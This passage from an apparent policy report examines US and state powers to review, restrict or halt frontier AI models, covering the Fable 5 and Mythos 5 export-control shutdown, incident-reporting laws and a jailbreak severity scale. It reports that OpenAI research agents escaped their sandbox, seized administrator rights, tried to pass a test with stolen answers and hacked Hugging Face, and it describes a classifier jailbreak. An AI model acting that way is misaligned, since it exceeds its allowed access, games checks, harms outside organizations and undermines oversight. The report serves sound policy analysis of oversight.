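The third premise is that companies cannot safely refuse. Conner points out that Commerce acted against Anthropic only ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after that. Conner sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer of a future frontier model. The last premise is that Congress never explicitly authorized any of this.

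The third premise matters most, because a request that a company can freely turn down is not a license. OpenAI's explanation partly supports Conner. If accepting the limits was the best route to a broad release, OpenAI presumably expected to do worse by ignoring the request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. But OpenAI was already working with the government before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

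The administration's answer rests on the order, which calls the framework voluntary and disclaims mandatory licensing. The source who spoke to Axios about GPT-5.6 denied that the administration was suddenly taking a heavier hand, and said officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for unusually powerful models. The administration has a point about the law, because, as De Mooy notes, an executive order can create new mandatory rules only under powers that Congress has already granted. The framework also does not cover open models, which a general licensing system probably would.

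Still, Conner seems largely right about the few companies that build the strongest closed models. They can legally skip the review, but they know that Commerce can invoke another law. In some ways they are worse off than applicants for an ordinary license, who can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and suggests borrowing from export controls. These have long used published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's assessment methods stay classified. De Mooy also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and a maximum review period, after which a developer could release its model by default. For GPT-5.6, it was unclear when the 30 days began, what could extend them and what would happen when they ran out.

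Secrecy also makes favoritism hard for outsiders to detect, because there are no published criteria for trusted partners. In Conner's hypothetical example, the government gives one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party's. De Mooy put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 in early August and worried that researchers and smaller companies would never have the standing to negotiate a place.

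Conner wants the government to keep the power to restrict models. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to consider a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic and OpenAI both dislike the case-by-case approach and have pressed the administration to codify a review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* of late June.

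### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. No outside body checks the work, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

The order also gives the Treasury and DHS a share of responsibility for the benchmark, but they may well defer to the NSA because it is the intelligence and cybersecurity agency among the three. The wording is ambiguous, too. The order tells the agencies to determine the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's Director, which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or, as the Federation reads it, both.

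The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and already work with the Defense Department. They don't depend on money from developers, so they have no stake in whether a model is covered. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this would take more time and money, and a longer review would add to the delay that OpenAI complained about. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would give the Commerce Department a larger role than it has now.

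An outside assessor could catch a badly designed test or a wrong result, but would not widen the review beyond hacking, because the order limits the benchmark to cyber abilities.

### No power to halt a model after release

Section 3 does not let any agency suspend, restrict or withdraw a model after release. The 30 days of access come before release, and the order does not require a new review if the developer later changes the model or someone discovers a jailbreak. CAISI can test a model after release under its agreements, but it can only report what it finds and cannot make the developer act.

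The reviews could still make a later halt quicker and better informed, because officials would already know something about the model and whom to call at the company. But officials would first need to know that something had gone wrong. According to Axios, the framework companies saw in August had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before their release.

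## How does the government learn of an incident?

Officials can't consider a halt until someone tells them that something has gone wrong. RAND's 2025 study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* examines who should detect, escalate and contain a problem. Escalation was a weak point at OpenAI in 2026, both after the June 27 alert and after staff found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service.

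Probably no law required OpenAI to tell the government at either point. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers report the worst incidents to the state. Federal agencies depend mostly on what companies choose to share.

### California's duty to report

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. De Mooy warns that as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below this kind of threshold. A state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

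Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A loss of control causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

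A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

These definitions leave out some serious events. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt, even though nobody could then switch off the stolen copy.

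The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The developer submits the report through a portal run by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to decide which authority is appropriate, such as a law enforcement agency, and tell it.

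The report can be very short. The form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An official considering a halt would also want to know whether the incident was still going on and where the model was running, but the law does not require the form to cover either.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This gives California some information about models that a company never releases. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

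### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers have no duty under it yet. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the text, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law but gives developers much less time to report them.

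| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Receiving office for usual reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
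| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot easily delay reporting by continuing to investigate. The new office can also write rules requiring more information after an incident.

Each large developer must also give the office a main contact and two backups, and the main contact has to answer inquiries from other government bodies too. In an emergency, a federal official could use that list to reach the right person at a company.

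### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that the three state laws probably did not require a report of the attack. All three define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four kinds of incident require far more harm than the attack caused. The remaining kind, deception, has several conditions.

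The first condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They broke out of their sandbox and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might qualify. But they may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide this.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower and covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive behavior.

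The last condition, that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet because this incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. OpenAI's later technical report strengthens the case that the agents subverted its controls, since they had seized administrator rights on an internal service. The report does not settle whether the agents came any closer to killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

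Arnold and Llerena object that the law has this backwards. They argue that reports are supposed to help establish whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous an event was, which a developer often cannot tell without a proper investigation.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. But outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases go unreported. KQED noted that OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident the day before, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such failures. The others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred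 to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

### From the states to Washington

A report to California does not automatically reach a federal agency. The state's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass it to the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law sets no deadline for passing on a report and doesn't specify which federal agency should receive it. New York's office will have similar discretion.

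New York's office may share summaries of internal risk with other government bodies, while California's sharing clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They add that states often lack the expertise and resources to handle such matters themselves.

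The government may also learn of an incident from an employee. California bars frontier developers from punishing employees for going to a federal authority if their job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An employee who disagreed with the decision to let a test continue could use this protection, but would have to be fairly sure of the danger.

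No federal statute written for AI requires developers to report incidents. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious cyber incidents to CISA, but the duty depends on CISA's implementing rule and falls on the organization that is attacked. In the July attack, that organization was Hugging Face, which could not identify the model responsible. The White House task force's October instruction to report any rogue behavior covers far more than the state laws do, but no reporting statute backs it.

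Congress could change this. The AI Kill Switch Act includes a reporting rule, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy. California and New York could then accept a federal reporting scheme in place of their own if it was roughly as strict or stricter. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time, but California's law has no such requirement, so California could end up with less information than it gets now.

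The European Union might also tell federal officials about incidents. Arnold and Llerena expect the EU's AI Office to receive information useful to American security, which the EU could share under a confidentiality agreement.

### Voluntary channels

CISA's main forum for working with companies is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021. It held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in Virginia in June and in San Francisco in September, where officials and companies talked through their response to an invented AI security incident. CISA drew on the exercises for a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information about security incidents and flaws involving AI systems. The exercises gave participants some practice at working together on cybersecurity, but they did not cover a government order to halt a model.

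The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information-sharing and analysis center under DHS. Companies in several industries already use such centers to exchange warnings about threats. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) described a report that went further and called for the government to name AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. This designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and tools.

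However, CISA is not on the White House task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA's absence matters for a halt because those operators would have to cope if a model they relied on suddenly stopped.

The newest channel is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump's June order told the Treasury to form within 30 days. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which ones to fix first. Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reported its launch, which came on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. It brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*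 (2026). *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the program and describes its purpose as pooling and ranking flaws across critical infrastructure and coordinating the fixes.

By August, experts thought the government had promised too much, but they said Gold Eagle could still help organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

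Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws, so it would cover only part of an incident like the one at OpenAI. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software packages. OpenAI could have reported that flaw to Gold Eagle without mentioning that its agents had used it to escape.

Developers also share information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorized access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Few details about how the companies use it are public.

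Anthropic made its own promises to the government in June, after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and take part in the clearinghouse.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A promise to report "significant" jailbreaks requires a way to tell which ones are significant. Anthropic argued that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, which left governments without a standard for when to act. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of the scale's four criteria cover what an attacker gains from the jailbreak, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

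To see how the scale works, suppose a researcher finds that a model will write working attack code for one brand of water-pump controller if the request imitates a maintenance log. No other widely available tool can do this. The trick takes an expert two days and dozens of attempts, and the researcher tells only the developer. A week later, someone else posts online a single prompt that works on the first try.

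| Criterion | What gives a high score | When the researcher finds it | After the prompt appears online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak goes well beyond what existing tools can do | High | High |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Low | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill or effort | Low | High |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to find | Low | High |

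The model is the same in both columns, but two of the four scores went from low to high in a week. A report to the government would need updating, and a decision based on the first scores could soon be wrong. The proposal gave no formula for combining the scores, so officials would have to judge whether a narrow attack on water pumps was worse than a broad but weaker one.

The capability criterion would have put the jailbreak in the Fable 5 dispute near the bottom of the scale, because Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

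Anthropic planned to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic called the scale a work in progress, invited other companies to join and expected to share more details soon. The June order and the California and New York laws predate the scale and do not use it.

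Even if every developer adopted the scale, it would not cover a model that misbehaves without a jailbreak, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Would a faster report have helped?

The July incident gives a rough test of the deadlines. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first confirmed case on public record in which AI models hacked an outside organization from start to finish without human direction. The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. The table assumes that a reporting duty applied and shows when a report would have been due, depending on which event started the reporting period.

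| Event starting the clock | 24-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27: monitoring raises an alert | June 28 | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: staff find that agents control an internal service | July 6 | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations | July 21 | July 23 | August 4 |

With a 72-hour deadline running from July 5, a report would have reached officials by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day deadline, it could have arrived as late as July 20, a week after the break-in ended. If the 15 days had started only on July 20, California would have been entitled to a report by August 4. By then OpenAI had shut down the research model and every related version it had found.

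SB 53's 15-day deadline is of little use in an emergency and makes more sense as a way for the state to learn from incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which drew on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, identifies seven basic design choices for a reporting system, including its policy goal and the action that follows a report. California chose mainly to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to manage risks while the law produces evidence for future policy. The report adds that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

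Good evidence takes time to collect. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its understanding of the attack, and worked with the research groups METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. This work could not have been finished in 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice first and a thorough report later if rapid reporting would interfere with fixing the problem. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, may not need a fast report.

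That seems right for the full report, but less so for the notice. A short message on July 8 saying that agents had taken over an internal service and were reaching the internet again could have given officials a reason to ask questions before anyone outside OpenAI was hurt. But this would have required a much lower reporting threshold and someone in government who could understand the message and act on it. A shorter deadline alone would have changed nothing, because the state laws probably did not cover the event and OpenAI's own leaders had not grasped how serious it was.

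In August, OpenAI urged California to adopt a stricter law requiring monitoring for potentially serious incidents while developers train and test their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could protect established developers from smaller competitors, but accepted that such protections may also be necessary.

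In November, the Governor of California released recommendations that would widen the range of incidents companies must report, require independently verified plans for shutting models down, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. For now, the office that receives California's incident reports can review them and pass them on, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model.

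## What happened in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown?

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were offline by about 10pm, and public access to Fable 5 did not resume until July 1. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use. Commerce did not publish the letter, so the public record consists mostly of leaks, anonymous sources and Anthropic's posts.

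### The release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted partners use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

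Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that most jailbreaks would get users answers only to those requests and not to dangerous ones.

Officials knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, a British government institute and several private organizations helped the company test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

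Officials had already begun to distrust Anthropic over an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organizations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. The White House first threatened export controls over this episode, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

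### From Amazon's report to the letter

Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings.

Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials that was meant to be about something else, that the officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Jassy did so the same day. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. According to Axios, at least five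 other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening or the next morning.

On Friday morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to decide how to respond. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. The deadline passed at 2:30pm with the models still running, and the letter arrived nearly three hours later.

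Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The restriction included deemed exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the letter cited a 2018 export control law and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but gave no evidence for this.

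The letter did not require a shutdown, and in principle Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The restriction also covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but kept its other models available.

### Two accounts of June 12

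David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's version in a post on X, and Anthropic gave its own in its statement that Friday night. Anonymous sources on both sides later added details.

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The release of Fable 5 | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order | The government explicitly approved the release |
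| The talks | Officials spent hours asking for cooperation, and export controls were a last resort | The government gave 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a security threat |
| A fix | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| The jailbreak | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It was narrow, and other public models could do the same |
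| The evidence | Amazon's report, which the NSA had seen | Officials gave only verbal evidence, and the letter had no details |

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and that Anthropic left them up until it received a binding letter.

Anthropic probably could not have fixed the jailbreak in 90 minutes. It eventually did so by training a new classifier, which it announced two and a half weeks later. The argument about a fix may matter less than it seems, though, because Anthropic could have withdrawn the model while it studied the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. But officials were asking Anthropic to withdraw its flagship product three days after launch, based on evidence the company had heard only over the phone. Anthropic had also recently filed to go public, which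 gave it a financial reason to keep the model available.

The complaint about the executive order is weak because the order set up a voluntary process that the agencies had not finished designing in June.

The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised this suspicion when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls. If it did influence the decision, fixing the jailbreak would not have resolved it, and Anthropic had no chance to respond to it.

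### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. It found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

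Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders would ask. Moussouris said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...". On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

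These findings are strong evidence of what the jailbreak had produced so far, but weaker evidence of what it might have produced with more effort. That is perhaps what worried officials, since a method that gets past a classifier once could be developed into a broader one. But Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this.

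The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and that model is one of those that reproduced Amazon's results. The fix therefore probably did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, though it did close a gap in the safeguards that had alarmed the government.

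CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is awkward for Commerce because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick restricted the models. Officials may still have been right to worry, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a flaw. Anthropic is also the only public source for the assessment, and it had an obvious interest in reporting it.

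### The terms of return

Talks began the next day. Quartz (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal account, reported that Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government on Saturday's calls, while Anthropic sent co-founder Tom Brown and its public policy chief, Sarah Heck. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Government officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think current methods cannot provide.

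Personalities seem to have mattered. People familiar with the talks said Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes some sense if the main worry was who could use the model, because the government could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce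 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Frenkel and Swanson reported in The New York Times that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reconsider its decision if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, and the company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

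Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day:

- It will give government testers expanded access before release to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
- Besides reporting significant jailbreaks and joining the Treasury's clearinghouse, it will show officials its threat reports before publication.
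- It will create teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment is broader than the June 2 order, which covers only hacking ability. Anthropic's wording could also cover a model with new abilities in biology. None of the four commitments gives officials a right to withdraw a model, but Commerce's letter left open the possibility of new controls. Anthropic also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

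### Who did each task?

Amazon found the jailbreak. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before launch, but had apparently either missed it or not thought it important. A company that hosts and sells a model has the skills and access to test it, and Amazon could also call cabinet members directly. But Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objected that a competitor's private report had set off the shutdown without independent validation or a public written record.

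It is less clear who judged the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, Commerce's export control office, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. White House officials had pointed to the NSA. Trump personally authorized the controls, according to Quartz. Kessler also said that other departments did not need to review this kind of letter, as they do an ordinary export license. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so whoever made the assessment had about a day.

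Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask who had prepared the technical evaluations and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. One of the four, Ted Lieu, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

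Commerce gave the order, and Anthropic carried it out in less than five hours. The federal government can therefore get a hosted model withdrawn from public use in an evening by sending a letter, provided the developer complies. The letter's legal force seems to have made the difference, because Anthropic had not acted on the 1pm demand but did act on the letter, which threatened criminal penalties. Because Anthropic complied, we don't know what the government would do if a developer ignored such a letter. The models did not resist the shutdown, and officials were worried about what people might do with them, not about a loss of control.

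What is usually called a shutdown was closer to a suspension of service. The letter restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop all inference. Fable 5 almost certainly kept running inside the company, since Anthropic and CAISI were testing its safeguards before public access resumed. Customers could see that the models were unavailable, but only Anthropic's records could show whether its foreign employees had stopped using them. No published account mentions a government check.

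DHS had no visible part in these events. Cai and Haslett name eight officials in the meeting or the calls, and none came from DHS. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), a guide to who was running AI policy that week, lists no one from the department either. The review process that CISA was helping to design was not ready. Cairncross and CAISI's Chris Fall held the technical meetings with Anthropic.

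### The effect on customers

Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most users could switch to an older Claude model, but businesses that had built products around Fable 5 had no time to prepare. One customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

The order also took a defensive tool away from allies. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. An analyst quoted in the article called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it cut off foreign governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defense. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in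 the UK had been using Fable 5. Politicians in France and Britain saw the episode as a reason to depend less on American AI.

This harm came more from the breadth of the order than from the decision to act. Rasser proposes a graduated response, in which a narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, a patch would have been enough. Officials had a stronger case for temporary restrictions if they believed foreign intelligence services were about to use the jailbreak, but they would still have needed a way to exempt trusted defenders. The list they approved on June 26 did this for American institutions, but it came two weeks late.

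### Was it retaliation?

Some people saw the order as punishment because Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months over military use of its models, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's known antipathy to Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*.

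Officials' comments give the suspicion some support. One told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had given it another chance now felt "they screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might settle the matter, which would be an odd way to address a technical danger. The order also applied only to Anthropic, although the company found that other companies' models could reproduce what had alarmed officials.

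Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and a good deal of evidence fits his denial. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and several other companies also raised concerns. The White House had been repairing its relationship with Anthropic that spring. The NSA's worries about who had access to Mythos began before the jailbreak. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests officials were worried about this level of hacking ability in general.

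OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. This could reflect unequal treatment, but OpenAI complied with its request, and Anthropic did not take its models down when officials first told it to. Most likely, officials had a real security concern, and bad relations with Anthropic made them quicker to use their strongest tool. Commerce could have better addressed suspicions of unequal treatment by publishing a written finding and the standard it had applied. Instead, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order, which is supposed to be voluntary.

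## Which existing laws allow a federal halt?

The Commerce Department acted in June under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which restricts foreign access to sensitive technology. Officials could also try sanctions law, defense production powers, emergency powers over communications and electricity, or a lawsuit. Each covers only part of what a halt requires, and no court has ruled on whether any of them applies to a running frontier model.

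### A license requirement by letter

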